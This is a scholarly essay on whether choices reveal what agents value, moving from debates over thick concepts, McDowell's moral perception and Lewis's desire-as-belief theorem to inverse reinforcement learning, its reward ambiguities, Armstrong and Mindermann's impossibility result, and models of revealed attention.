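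In the second pattern, the description contains another evaluation. The Spartans at Thermopylae were courageous because Greek civilisation was worth the risk of death, while a man who risks death to keep a robber from taking a nickel is foolhardy. We can't tell courage from foolhardiness without judging which goals are good. Cruelty works similarly if it means causing some evil out of desire for it or indifference to it. On this analysis, the surgeons weren't cruel, because they neither desired their patients' pain nor were indifferent to it. The person who ruins a young talent does count as cruel, provided that wasted talent is an evil.

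This is a good defence of the view that we can analyse thick concepts into thin ones plus description, but it gives up the neutral belief that the two-part account attributes to M. On the first pattern, believing that D is spontaneous might mean believing that she is unguarded in whatever ways make people better for being so. M's belief then includes a judgement about what is good, so an observer has to know something about M's values before he can state what she believes about D. Elstein and Hurka deliberately leave open whether such a judgement is a belief or the expression of an attitude.

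Their opponents could reply that this gets the order of explanation wrong, because we may not be able to tell whether a goal is good in the way that matters to integrity until we have judged whether sticking to it shows integrity. Elstein and Hurka find this implausible, because it would mean someone could know that a goal was good in the ways relevant to courage and benevolence but have no idea whether it was good in the way relevant to integrity. They seem right about courage, since Greece was worth saving whether or not anyone fought for it. It is harder to say what good a spontaneous person achieves that we could recognise without already valuing spontaneity.

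Väyrynen, in *Thick Concepts and Underdetermination*, doubts that evaluation belongs to the meaning of thick words. Thrasymachus, in Plato's *Republic*, despises justice, yet he seems to be talking about the same thing as the people who praise it. If he is, the meaning of "just" can't include the claim that just arrangements are good. People may also avoid a word for reasons other than thinking it would make their statement false. Someone who rejects the ideal of chastity will hesitate to say "Isolde is chaste", but also to say "Isolde isn't chaste" or to ask whether she is, although neither the denial nor the question praises her. This suggests that speakers who use the word take the ideal for granted without stating it. An outsider who is bad at predicting how insiders will use the word may therefore understand it but not know what they are willing to say.

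In a second reply, *Shapelessness in Context*, Väyrynen supposes that McDowell is right and no neutral pattern unites all cruel acts. Similarly, there may be no pattern to what we call "pain" or "belief" that we could state without psychological words. If many ordinary words can't be defined in independent terms, the difficulty of defining "cruel" neutrally has a general explanation that has nothing to do with value. Väyrynen allows that people's evaluations may affect where they apply thick words, and that neutral definitions may be unavailable, but he denies that either fact makes evaluation part of the words' meaning.

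Roberts wants to clarify the view that thick concepts can't be split, and she agrees that McDowell's argument doesn't establish it. She points out that his original remarks concerned all evaluation, including thin concepts like good. In her account, anyone who holds the view must accept that no neutral similarity unites the things that fall under an evaluative concept. They must also accept a radical form of holism, on which a feature that counts in favour of an act in one situation may count against it in another.

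The outsider's difficulty is therefore a good objection to the simplest split, between a neutral description that determines which cases the word applies to and a reaction to that description, but not to every model of beliefs and preferences. An economist can include "D is spontaneous" among M's beliefs, much as he can list "taking the last apple" among a guest's options, but only if somebody who understands M's values has told him how M uses the word.

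### Whether seeing is enough to act

Suppose a kind woman notices a man slumped at a station and goes to help him. A Humean explains this by her belief that he is ill and her desire to help people who are ill. McDowell, in *Virtue and Reason*, holds that the way she sees the situation can explain what she does. He can agree that she wants to help. But in his view, we attribute that desire to her because we already understand how the man's need strikes her, and the desire adds nothing to the explanation.

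How it strikes her depends on what she thinks is important in general. Bergqvist quotes McDowell's remark that we see the consistency in a virtuous person's actions only if we grasp "his conception of how to live". The woman stops for the slumped man, walks past another who is dozing in the sun, and leaves a tearful friend alone because the friend would hate to be seen crying. A Humean will say that her conception of how to live is just a set of long-standing desires. McDowell replies that she can't state it as a principle that someone without her sensitivity could accept and then apply. Her general concern exists only in how she sees each case.

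The obvious difficulty is that people seem to see the same thing and remain unmoved. Carl saw that the man needed help and didn't care. McDowell answers that such people don't see quite what the kind woman sees. Even someone who stops to help after struggling with her wish to catch the train sees the man's need imperfectly, because the wish clouds her view. The fully virtuous person knows that she will miss the train, but in these circumstances that is for her no reason at all to keep going, rather than a weaker reason.

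This looks too convenient. Carl might pass any test on the man's condition, and if the only sign of his clouded view is that he walked on, McDowell has simply defined "seeing" so that it leads to action. McDowell's account may also imply that Carl and the woman have different beliefs, even though they seem to agree when each says "he needs help".

Kieran Setiya, in *Murdoch on the Sovereignty of Good* (2013), finds a better answer in Murdoch's idea that people can grasp the same concept more or less well. Murdoch thought that we understand other people to different degrees, up to a perfect understanding that we can aim at but never reach. Setiya proposes that Carl and the woman share the concept of need and believe the same thing about the man, but that fully grasping this concept would include being moved to respond. So Carl's belief can be true and sincere even though he only partly grasps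 the concept.

Setiya can treat Carl's failure to respond as we would treat a similar failure in logic. A student may accept that if it is raining the match is off, and that it is raining, and still not conclude that the match is off. He has some idea of what "if" means, since he can repeat the rule and recognise examples. But we would say he hasn't fully understood it, and we wouldn't explain his failure by saying he lacks a desire to draw conclusions.

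A Humean can ask why being moved should count as part of understanding need, even though the parallel is attractive. If Carl only partly understands the man's need, he should make other mistakes too, such as not realising that the man is ashamed or misjudging which offers of help would humiliate him. Indifferent people often make such mistakes, but Julius King, the perceptive manipulator in Murdoch's novel, doesn't seem to.

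Depression is a harder case. A doctor who has lost all feeling for her patients may still be able to explain their needs as well as ever. It would be strange to say that she lost part of the concept when she fell ill and regained it when she recovered. Setiya could answer that her illness prevents her from using what she understands, just as a migraine can stop a mathematician from following a proof. But then understanding moves people only when some further condition is met, and a Humean will suspect that this condition is desire.

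### Lewis's theorem

If a belief about what is good can move someone by itself, perhaps wanting something is the same as believing that it would be good. David Lewis, who sided with Hume, argued in *Desire as Belief* (1988) that equating the two conflicts with the mathematics of rational choice.

Take Max and Leo, the brothers who disagreed about visiting their father, and let A be the proposition that Max will visit him on Sunday. P(A) is the probability that Leo gives to A, and V(A) is how much he wants it to be true. For simplicity, a visit is either good or not, with values 1 and 0. The thesis that desire is belief about the good then becomes

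V(A) = P(A is good).

If Leo is 70% sure that a visit would be good, he wants it with strength 0.7. Any rational person's desire for something has to match her confidence that it would be good, whatever she later learns.

Lewis also needs an assumption about learning. In the decision theory he used, V(A) is an average over the different ways in which A could come true, weighted by how probable each one is given A. Learning that A is true doesn't alter these weights, so it leaves V(A) unchanged. But after Leo learns A, the thesis makes V(A) equal to the probability that A is good given A. If V(A) is the same before and after, then

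P(A is good) = P(A is good, given A).

In other words, A and "A is good" must be independent. Learning that Max is coming can't change how confident Leo is that a visit would be good, and this must stay true after any other evidence he might receive.

It doesn't stay true. Suppose Leo begins with four equally likely cases, so that whether Max visits is independent of whether a visit would be good. Then an aunt tells him, "If a visit from Max wouldn't be good, you can be sure he'll come." If Leo believes her, he rules out only the case in which a visit wouldn't be good and Max stays away. He has learned that either A is true or A is good. Later Max rings to say that he is coming.

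| Case | At first | After the aunt's remark | After Max's call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max comes, and a visit is good | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Max comes, and a visit is not good | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Max stays away, and a visit would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Max stays away, and a visit would not be good | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability that a visit is good | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

According to the thesis, Leo wants the visit with strength 2/3 after talking to his aunt and with strength 1/2 after the call. This contradicts the assumption about learning, which implies that the call can't change how much he wants it.

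The result does not depend on these particular numbers. As long as Leo starts out unsure whether Max will come and unsure whether a visit would be good, and the two are independent, his aunt's remark raises the probability that a visit would be good but leaves unchanged the probability that it would be good given that Max comes. Lewis also showed that the problem remains when goodness comes in degrees and desire matches the amount of goodness a person expects.

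### Ways around the theorem

Huw Price replied in 1989 that the thesis should use a conditional probability from the start. How much Leo wants the visit should depend on how likely it is to be good if it happens:

V(A) = P(A is good, given A).

In the table this is 1/2 at every stage, so the conflict disappears. The revision also makes sense in itself, since cases in which Max never comes give Leo no reason to want a visit more. Lewis replied in a second paper, in 1996, that this version only requires all rational people to share one basic desire, for the possibilities that are good. They then combine this desire with their beliefs as Humeans have always described. A Humean would deny that reason requires the shared desire, but could accept the rest. Price's equation therefore shows that beliefs about the good can fix how much someone wants a thing, but not whether they do so by replacing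 desire.

In *Desire Beyond Belief* (2004), Alan Hájek and Philip Pettit pointed out that Lewis's proof treats "A is good" as the same proposition throughout. Suppose instead that what "good" picks out depends on the speaker's present state of mind, a little as what "nearby" picks out depends on the speaker's location. Then "a visit would be good" expresses a different proposition when Leo's beliefs change, and the 2/3 and the 1/2 in the table no longer measure his confidence in a single claim. Theories that tie goodness to the agent's own attitudes can avoid Lewis's conclusion this way. Murdoch could not easily do so, since M is trying to find out what D is like, and D doesn't change when M's state of mind does.

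Others, including Richard Bradley and Christian List in 2009 and Orri Stefánsson in 2014, questioned the assumption that learning A leaves V(A) unchanged. Someone who thinks that desires follow beliefs about value should expect new evidence about value to change desires. Once Leo has heard his aunt's remark, Max's call is such evidence, so it seems reasonable for Leo to become less keen on the visit. The defender then has to give up Lewis's way of calculating V(A), in which the call makes no difference.

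Stefánsson also argued that the assumption fails on common interpretations of desirability. If V(A) measures how welcome the news of A would be, it should fall to zero once Leo knows that Max is coming, because the visit is no longer news to him. This undermines Lewis's proof, but it also creates a problem for the original thesis. If V(A) is then zero and still equals the probability that the visit is good, Leo must be certain that the visit isn't good. A defender could avoid this by reading "good" as "better than Leo currently expects", but then the meaning of "good" changes with his beliefs, which makes this reply similar to Hájek and Pettit's.

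In *Desire as Belief* (2021), Alex Gregory argues instead that to want to do something is to believe that one has a reason to do it. Unlike the simple equation, this view distinguishes how confident someone is that she has a reason from how strong she takes that reason to be. Leo, for example, may be certain that he has a slight reason to ring his father and only half sure that he has a very strong reason to visit him. The distinction isn't enough on its own, given Lewis's result about degrees of goodness. But a defender of Gregory's view can add that V(A) is an overall assessment of A and everything likely to accompany it, and needn't equal the strength of any single desire.

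The theorem applies only to an exact match between two quantities. Believing that a dog is dangerous can make a person afraid, but the strength of the fear need not equal the probability of a bite. Similarly, a belief that something is good may produce a desire, or make it irrational not to have one, without being identical to it. The theorem also does not affect the view that a desire is an appearance of good, because that view does not require how good a cigarette looks to a reluctant smoker to match her degree of belief that it is good.

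The arithmetic of Leo's beliefs doesn't refute McDowell's claim about the kind woman either, because McDowell doesn't use a probability to measure how she sees the man. He needs to claim only that anyone who saw the man exactly as she does, and had the same conception of how to live, would be moved to help. The example of the depressed doctor suggests that this may be false, but if it is, the reason lies in how people's minds work.

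## Inferring a reward function from behaviour

A Humean explains what someone does by what she believes and what she wants. Inverse reinforcement learning reverses this explanation. An observer records what an agent does, assumes a rule by which wants turn into actions, and infers what the agent wanted. The computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998. Nobody can observe the reward functions of people and animals directly, and he hoped that a method for inferring them would help to explain behaviour and let machines learn skills from experts. Two years later, he and Andrew Ng published three algorithms in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*.

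The economists' model of Lena's journeys to work treated each choice separately. But many choices affect which options come next, and people often put up with something dull to reach something better. The observer then has to consider whole sequences of actions.

### When a policy is optimal

Suppose Ines is visiting a museum and is always in one of three states: the foyer, the gift shop or the gallery. Every ten minutes she takes one of two actions, going on or staying. Transition probabilities give the chance that an action in one state leads to each next state. In this museum they are all 0 or 1. Going on takes her from the foyer to the shop and from the shop to the gallery. The gallery is the last room, so both actions keep her there. A discount factor, γ, makes later rewards count for less. If γ is ½, a reward ten minutes from now counts half as much as the same reward now. A policy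 assigns an action to each state, and Ines's policy is always to go on.

The observer knows all this, but doesn't know what ten minutes in each room is worth to her. Ng and Russell found a condition that tells him which answers fit. In the form that Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate, a policy of always taking action a1 is optimal exactly when

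(P_a1 − P_a)(I − γP_a1)^−1 R ≥ 0 for every other action a.

R lists the reward for each state, P_a1 and P_a are tables of the transition probabilities for actions a1 and a, and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP_a1)^−1 R gives the total value of starting in each state and taking a1 forever. This total is the reward in that state, plus γ times the expected reward one step later, plus γ² times the expected reward two steps later, and so on. The first bracket compares where a1 and a lead. From every state, a1 must lead to a next state that is, on average, at least as good as the one a leads to, assuming the agent takes a1 from then on.

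Let f, s and g be the rewards of the foyer, the shop and the gallery. If Ines always goes on, being in the gallery is worth g + g/2 + g/4 and so on, which adds up to 2g. Being in the shop is worth s + g, and being in the foyer is worth f + s/2 + g/2. Going on from the shop is optimal if 2g is at least s + g, which means g is at least s. Going on from the foyer is optimal if s + g is at least 2f.

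Rewards of 0, 0 and 4 pass both tests. So do 0, 3 and 4, which would mean Ines quite likes the shop, and 0, −3 and 4, which would mean she dislikes it and puts up with it to reach the gallery. Rewards of zero everywhere also pass, for any policy in any task, because they make the left side of the condition zero. If nothing matters to Ines, no other route would be better for her. Komanduru and Honorio call this solution degenerate, since it makes every policy optimal, and show that for some policies it is the only solution. The assumption of optimality therefore rules something out, as the economists' axioms did, but often not much.

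To choose among the reward functions that fit, Ng and Russell looked for the one under which the observed actions beat the next best alternatives by the largest margin, with a limit on the size of any reward and a penalty for large ones. Suppose the limit is 4. With no penalty, the rule gives the gallery 4 and the other two rooms −4, so the observer concludes that Ines strongly dislikes the foyer and the shop. With a penalty of 1.2 per point, the gallery gets 4 and the other rooms get 0. With a penalty of 2, every room gets 0. Ines behaves the same way in all three cases, so the differences in what the observer concludes about her come from the penalty.

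### Agents who sometimes choose worse options

Most later methods allow for hesitation and mistakes. They commonly assume that the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value:

P(a | s) is proportional to e^(αQ(s, a)).

Here Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent gets by taking action a in state s and choosing as well as possible afterwards. The number α measures how reliably the agent picks the better action. Computer scientists call an agent who follows this rule Boltzmann-rational. If α is 1 and the rewards are 0, 0 and 4, leaving the shop is worth 4 to Ines and staying another ten minutes is worth 2, so she leaves about 88% of the time.

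In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir combined such evidence with the observer's prior beliefs. Suppose an observer begins by thinking it equally likely that Ines loves the shop (0, 4, 0), doesn't care about it (0, 0, 4) or dislikes it (0, −3, 4). She would then leave the shop 2%, 88% or 97% of the time, respectively. After seeing her leave once, he should revise the probabilities to about 1%, 47% and 52%. One observation nearly rules out that she loves the shop, but hardly separates indifference from dislike. Watching more visits would help, because she would linger more in the foyer if she disliked the shop, going on from there 56% of the time, compared with 73% if she didn't care.

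Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), applied a similar rule to whole routes. Their method describes each route by its features, such as its length or number of turns. It then assigns probabilities to routes, spreading them as evenly as possible while matching the average features of the observed routes. When the outcome of each action is certain, the probability of a route rises exponentially with its total reward. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the method as choosing the most non-committal reward that fits. Ziebart's group used the method on GPS records from a road network with hundreds of thousands of states, and could predict where drivers were going from the first part of a journey.

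This success shows that the method can be very useful for prediction. It is weaker evidence of what drivers care about, because somebody has to choose the features first. The exponential rule also can't distinguish strong desires from careful choosing, since doubling all of Ines's rewards and halving α leaves every probability the same.

### Different rewards, same behaviour

Even unlimited data from one museum may not determine the reward. The lecture notes *Inverse RL* discuss reward shaping, a transformation that Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell studied in 1999. It assigns each state an arbitrary number Φ and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the agent's reward whenever she moves from s to s′. Suppose Φ is 10 for the shop and 0 for the other two rooms, and the original rewards are 0, 0 and 4.

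| Move | Original reward | Added | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| foyer to shop | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| stay in foyer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| shop to gallery | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| stay in shop | 0 | −5 | −5 |
| stay in gallery | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The new rewards seem to describe a different person, who gets a thrill from walking into the shop and then suffers for as long as she is there, most of all on leaving. But the best policy hasn't changed. From the shop, the value of going on has fallen from 4 to −6, and the value of staying for one more step has fallen from 2 to −8. From the foyer, the values are still 2 and 1.

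The additions cancel because Ines loses on the next step whatever she gained from Φ on entering a room. Over a whole visit, only −Φ for her starting room remains, and it is the same for every route. This shifts the value of all her actions equally, so the differences between them don't change and the exponential rule predicts the same hesitations. Nobody could tell the two versions of Ines apart by watching them in this museum.

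Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), studied when an observer can identify the reward more precisely. They considered agents who get a small bonus for varying their choices, and who therefore follow a version of the exponential rule. In a single environment, the rewards that fit such an agent's policy differ only by shaping. But if the observer sees the agent act on the same reward with two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, he can recover the reward up to a constant.

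Suppose the museum is about to close and Ines is in the foyer with time for only one more move, so later rewards count for nothing. With the original rewards, she has no reason to enter the shop. With the new ones, she gains 5 by doing so. Her behaviour in the last ten minutes can therefore distinguish the two sets of rewards, even though years of ordinary visits would not.

Restricting the form of the reward also helps. If the observer assumes that Ines's reward depends only on which room she is in, he can exclude the new rewards in the table, since they make leaving the shop worse than staying there. The only ambiguity left in this museum is a constant added to every room's reward. In 2021, Kuno Kim and colleagues gave conditions for identifying the reward in tasks where each action has only one possible outcome. Assuming that reward depends only on where someone is can be wrong, though,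 because people also care about how they got there. For example, someone might enjoy a view only if she has climbed the hill.

These results rely on the agent's imperfections. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that an expert who always takes the best action shows only which action is best, not how much better it is than the others. Even a systematic bias can be informative. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational agent keeps away from a hole regardless of what the nearby rewards are worth. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so an observer can infer which reward is larger, but only if the observer already knows that the agent is an optimist.

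Researchers have not found a way to remove the shaping ambiguity using data from a single environment. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) accepts this ambiguity and uses a least-squares rule to pick one of the rewards that fit the data. This gives statisticians a definite target to estimate, but it doesn't show that the agent has that reward.

### When the decision model is wrong

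All these methods require the observer to assume a model of how the agent makes decisions. Usually the observer assumes that the agent is optimal, that she is Boltzmann-rational, or that she balances reward against keeping her choices varied. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out how far an agent's real behaviour can depart from each of these models before the observer draws false conclusions about her reward. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they found that very mild errors in the model can cause very large errors in the inferred reward.

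In the museum example, Ines doesn't care about the shop, and her discount factor is ½. An observer sees how often she lingers in each room but wrongly assumes she is more patient, with a discount factor of 0.9. If he sets the foyer's value at 0, the only rewards that reproduce her behaviour are about 1.3 for the gallery and −0.9 for the shop. His model fits the data perfectly, and he concludes that she dislikes the shop. He might then lead her around it through an equally quick back corridor.

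Very small differences in behaviour can also have a large effect on the inferred values, because the exponential rule turns the odds of an action into a difference in value. Suppose one person makes a bad choice once in a thousand times and another makes it once in a million. Their error rates differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point, but with α fixed at 1, the observer infers that the choice is twice as bad for the second person, with a gap of 13.8 rather than 6.9. If the second person is only more careful, the observer has mistaken her carefulness for a stronger desire.

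People's errors are also often systematic. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. She probably underestimated the work. An observer who assumes her mistakes are random can't rule out that she overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later. He could correct for her bias if he knew about it, which raises the question of whether he could learn both her bias and her reward from the same behaviour.

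### Three explanations of one visitor

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that behaviour alone can't determine both an agent's reward function and its decision model. They call the decision model a planner, a function that takes a reward function and produces a policy. An explanation of somebody's behaviour is then a planner and a reward function that together produce her policy.

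Many pairs of a reward function and a planner produce the policy of always going on. Ines may value the gallery at 4 and choose what is best by her own standards. She may value it at −4 and always choose what is worst by those standards. Or she may value nothing and have a fixed habit of going on. More generally, any reward function fits any policy, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces that policy.

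More observations don't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already suppose that the observer knows the policy perfectly, including what the agent would do in situations that never arise. This is the ideal record that a defender of the evidential claim could appeal to in the station example. An observer who had it could distinguish Nora from Carl, but couldn't distinguish a Carl who doesn't care from one who cares very much and reliably does the opposite of what he thinks best.

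Asking an agent what it likes doesn't help either if we treat the answer only as more behaviour. If Ines says she loves the gallery, the anti-rational explanation is that she hates it and also picks the worst thing to say about it.

Preferring simple explanations does not rule these out. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any program that produces a planner and a reward can also produce the policy if we add a short instruction to apply the planner to the reward, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. But a program for the policy also needs only a short addition to produce the pair "no reward, and a habit of doing this", so that pair is always among the simplest. The same is true of a pair in which the agent gets a point for doing whatever she does. This resembles the economist's trick of redescribing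 every option by its menu, which let all 24 records pass.

The anti-rational explanation is almost as simple as the true one. The program needs only two extra minus signs to reverse both the planner and the reward, and these cancel out, so the behaviour stays the same. A preference for simplicity therefore can't distinguish what a person wants from what she most wants to avoid.

The argument has some gaps. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the true explanation is very short. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such cases by requiring a reasonable language, in which the short additions really are short. They also only conjecture that the true pair is much more complex than the simplest ones. They argue that an accurate account of human irrationality contains a lot of detail. In one experiment, for example, the last digits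 of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to include how large these effects are and whom they affect.

The conjecture is plausible, but the result about opposites doesn't depend on it. Even if no pair were simpler than the true one, its opposite would be about equally simple, and someone trying to help Ines would still have to choose between them. Armstrong and Mindermann also use an earlier theorem to show how much a helper could lose if he has no idea which reward function is correct. For any policy he follows, there is some reward function on which he loses at least half as much as he would under the worst possible policy.

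Earlier parts of the debate about desire suggest why these explanations seem absurd. If Ines has no reward and a habit of walking on, she is very like Quinn's man who turns on radios. We can predict what she will do without knowing what she sees in it. If she instead heads for whatever looks worst to her, she fails Anscombe's test, because she can't say what is good about her choice, as even Satan could. When we dismiss both explanations, we assume that people generally go towards what appears good to them in some respect. Stocker and Velleman doubted that this is always true, but an observer can accept their doubts and still need it to be true most of the time.

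### An attempt to learn the biases

Shah and colleagues tested how well they could infer rewards under weaker assumptions. They simulated agents moving around random 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares had positive or negative rewards. Some agents were optimal. Others planned only a short way ahead, overestimated or underestimated the chance of slipping, gave in to nearby temptations without expecting to, or took a longer and more dangerous route to avoid being tempted. Including a noisy version of each, there were twelve kinds of agent.

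Shah and colleagues had 8,000 demonstrations and used a neural network to imitate the agent's planning. In one method, they trained the network on 7,000 tasks with known rewards, and then inferred the rewards for the other 1,000. In another method, which used no known rewards, they first trained the network to copy simulated optimal agents, and then adjusted the planner and the estimated rewards together. Both methods relied on the assumption that an agent plans the same way in similar grids. The researchers scored each method by planning optimally for the inferred reward and measuring how much of the maximum true reward this earned. They also tested how often each method predicted the agent's moves after the walls had changed.

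| Method | Reward earned, average over 12 kinds of agent | Reward earned, optimal agent | Moves predicted, optimal agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network assumes an optimal agent | 67.0% | 87.3% | 61.3% |
| Network assumes a Boltzmann-rational agent | 79.7% | 73.9% | 59.8% |
| Network learns planner from known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Network learns both, starting from optimal | 86.4% | 88.5% | 63.6% |
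| Network learns both, with no starting assumption | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.4% |
| Exact planner in place of the network | 71.9% | 98.1% | 25.7% |

On average, learning the bias worked better than assuming a fixed model with the same network. But Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from using a network instead of an exact planner was much larger than this benefit. Their comparison used the optimal agent, for which the exact planner earned 98.1%. The exact planner also did better than learning from known rewards for all five biased agents without noise. But it did much worse for most noisy agents, and earned only 8.7% for the unbiased noisy one. Their pessimistic conclusion therefore holds for agents who act consistently on their plans, but real people may be more like the noisy agents.

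Of the six methods, the network that began with no assumption about rationality was the best at predicting what the optimal agent would do in changed grids, but the rewards it inferred were almost useless. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that this can happen, and here it happened with an ordinary learning algorithm. This result matters more for the evidential claim, because it shows that an observer can't check whether he has found what an agent values just by checking whether he predicts her well.

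Both successful learning methods needed something that the demonstrations didn't supply. One needed the true rewards for most of the tasks, and the other relied on the assumption that agents are nearly optimal. All the agents were simulated, and the researchers had 7,000 true rewards to train on because they had written them, but nobody has that information about real people.

### How people read one another

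People constantly work out what other people want, and they often agree about it. When a customer waves an empty wine glass, the waiter concludes that she wants more. He doesn't wonder whether she hates wine and always asks for what she hates. It would be strange if a theorem showed that he can't know this.

Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the theorem applies to people too. If people succeed in inferring each other's aims from behaviour, they must share assumptions about which aims are likely and which ways of pursuing them are sensible. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and argue that people can't have learned them from observation alone.

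This is a good answer, although it doesn't explain where the assumptions come from. The waiter can draw on more than other people's behaviour. He knows that he usually asks for what he wants himself, and he can suppose that the customer is much like him. He probably also learned the word "want" from adults who already treated his reaching and crying as attempts to get things. This makes it reasonable to assume that the customer isn't anti-rational, in the way that it is reasonable to think other people feel pain, though it doesn't prove it.

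Agreement is weaker evidence of success, because people who share an assumption also share its mistakes. Most of us would wrongly think Nora callous if we saw her walk past a man slumped on the floor. Assumptions also differ between groups. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. People are probably best at inferring simple aims, such as getting another glass of wine, and worst at inferring aims they don't share.

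Evidence from inside the agent could test some assumptions that behaviour can't. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has an excellent poker hand and calls Bob's bet instead of folding. Only one unlikely pair of cards would beat her, but Bob is playing very confidently. Perhaps she wants the money and judges from the cards that she will win, or perhaps she wants to flatter Bob by losing and judges from his confidence that she will lose. If we could read the procedure she follows, we might see whether it uses the cards or Bob's manner, and whether she calls when she expects to win or when she expects to lose. But we would first have to know which parts of the procedure represent the cards and which represent Bob, and nobody has labelled those parts in a human brain.

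Armstrong and Mindermann have shown that even a complete record of everything someone would do does not reveal what she values unless the observer makes assumptions about how she chooses. This refutes the evidential claim if it means that no such assumptions are needed. A weaker version still holds, that choices reveal what someone values to an observer who already has a roughly correct model of how she decides. Hausman made a similar point about beliefs.

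Every science needs assumptions. An astronomer, for example, has to assume something about how her telescope bends light, but she can test that by pointing it at a lamp whose position she knows. To test an assumption about how choices reflect wants, an observer would have to know already what someone wants on some occasion, and he can't learn that from choices alone. So his assumptions have to include a judgement about what it makes sense to want. Critics of choice-based theories say people bring such judgements with them when they look at one another.

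A strict behaviourist may deny that there is anything to infer beyond Ines's choices. For Gul and Pesendorfer, it makes no difference whether she loves the gallery, hates it or walks on out of habit, because all three imply the same choices. This is defensible if we only want to predict her route or build a machine that copies it. But suppose a guide finds a door from the foyer straight to the gallery. He should show it to her if she loves the gallery and keep her away from it if she hates the gallery. If she walks on out of habit and has no reward at all, it doesn't matter what he does. A complete record of her choices, including what she would do if he showed her the door, fits all three explanations, so he can't use it to decide whether to show her the door.

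## Inferring what the agent noticed and believed

A defender of choice-based methods can reply that the observer who misjudged Nora at the station used a bad decision model. Economists and computer scientists can treat what an agent noticed and believed as additional unknowns, and try to infer these and her preferences together from her behaviour. If they succeed, her choices can be evidence of how things looked to her before she chose.

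Every new unknown gives the observer another way to explain the same behaviour. Any choice fits any preference if the observer can assume that the agent overlooked all the other options. Each method therefore restricts what agents can overlook or get wrong, and its conclusions depend on how accurate that restriction is.

### What a changed choice shows about attention

*Revealed Attention* (Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay, 2012) assumes that if an agent doesn't notice an option, removing it doesn't change what she notices. Let Γ(S) be the options she notices on the menu S. If a is on the menu but not in Γ(S), then Γ(S) = Γ(S without a). The paper calls a Γ that meets this condition an attention filter, and also assumes that the agent picks the option she likes best among those she notices.

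Suppose Tess books hotels on a website that lists the Harbour (x), the Station (y) and the Park (z). When all three have rooms, she books the Harbour. When the Park is full, she books the Station:

C({x, y, z}) = x

C({x, y}) = y

These choices violate the weak axiom, but they also show that Tess noticed the Park when it had rooms. If she hadn't, its disappearance wouldn't have changed what she noticed, and she would have booked the Harbour again. Since she noticed the Park and booked the Harbour, she prefers the Harbour to the Park.

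We can't tell whether Tess prefers the Harbour to the Station. Perhaps the booking site's first page shows only two hotels and she never looks at the second page. She sees the Harbour and the Park at first. When the Park is full, the Station moves up to the first page, and she books it because she likes it best. Or perhaps the site opens at the district with the most vacancies, and at the station district if there is a tie. The Harbour and the Park are both in the old town, so she sees those two first. Once the Park is full, the two districts are tied and she sees only the Station, although she would rather have the Harbour.

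Marketing researchers have often found that adding an option nobody picks can make people switch to another one. They call this the attraction effect, and the added option a decoy. In Tess's case, the Park could be a decoy for the Harbour. Masatlioglu and colleagues explain the effect by changes in what people notice, and cite a 1994 experiment as support. They acknowledge a rival explanation, that the decoy gives people a reason to choose a similar but better option. If so, Tess may have noticed all three hotels every time, and the Harbour looked better to her beside the Park. Her choices would then reflect a change in how good an option seemed, which the model doesn't include.

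When the condition on attention holds, the method can correct a natural mistake. Suppose a shop has two aisles with room for two products each. Cornflakes and porridge always go in the first aisle. Muesli goes there only when the cornflakes have sold out, because both come in large boxes that don't fit in one aisle together. Granola goes there only if space remains. A customer who never visits the second aisle buys porridge when all four are in stock. When the cornflakes sell out she buys muesli, and when the porridge sells out too she buys granola.

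The first change shows that she noticed the cornflakes and preferred porridge. The second shows that she prefers muesli to porridge, so she must also prefer muesli to cornflakes. Yet she never buys muesli when the shop has cornflakes, and she buys the cornflakes when those are the only two products left. The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a cautious rule for judging welfare without a theory of how people choose. The rule ranks cornflakes above muesli for this customer, the reverse of her own ranking.

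### Why consistent choosers reveal less

On this model, Omar no longer looks irrational for choosing the train over the bus, the bus over the bicycle and the bicycle over the train. Suppose he takes the train when all three are available. Removing the bus makes him switch to the bicycle, so he must have noticed the bus and preferred the train to it. He may like the bicycle best but overlook it whenever the bus is running. Or he may like the bicycle least, but overlook the train when the bicycle is the only other option.

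The method gives no information about what Lena noticed or preferred, because she obeyed the weak axiom, so removing an option that she didn't take never changes her choice. She may have compared every option and ranked the train first, or she may notice only the option she takes, in which case she might prefer cycling. When economists inferred her ranking from her choices, they assumed that she considered every option. Masatlioglu and colleagues point out that it is enough to assume she always considers at least two, because her choices from pairs then reveal her whole ranking.

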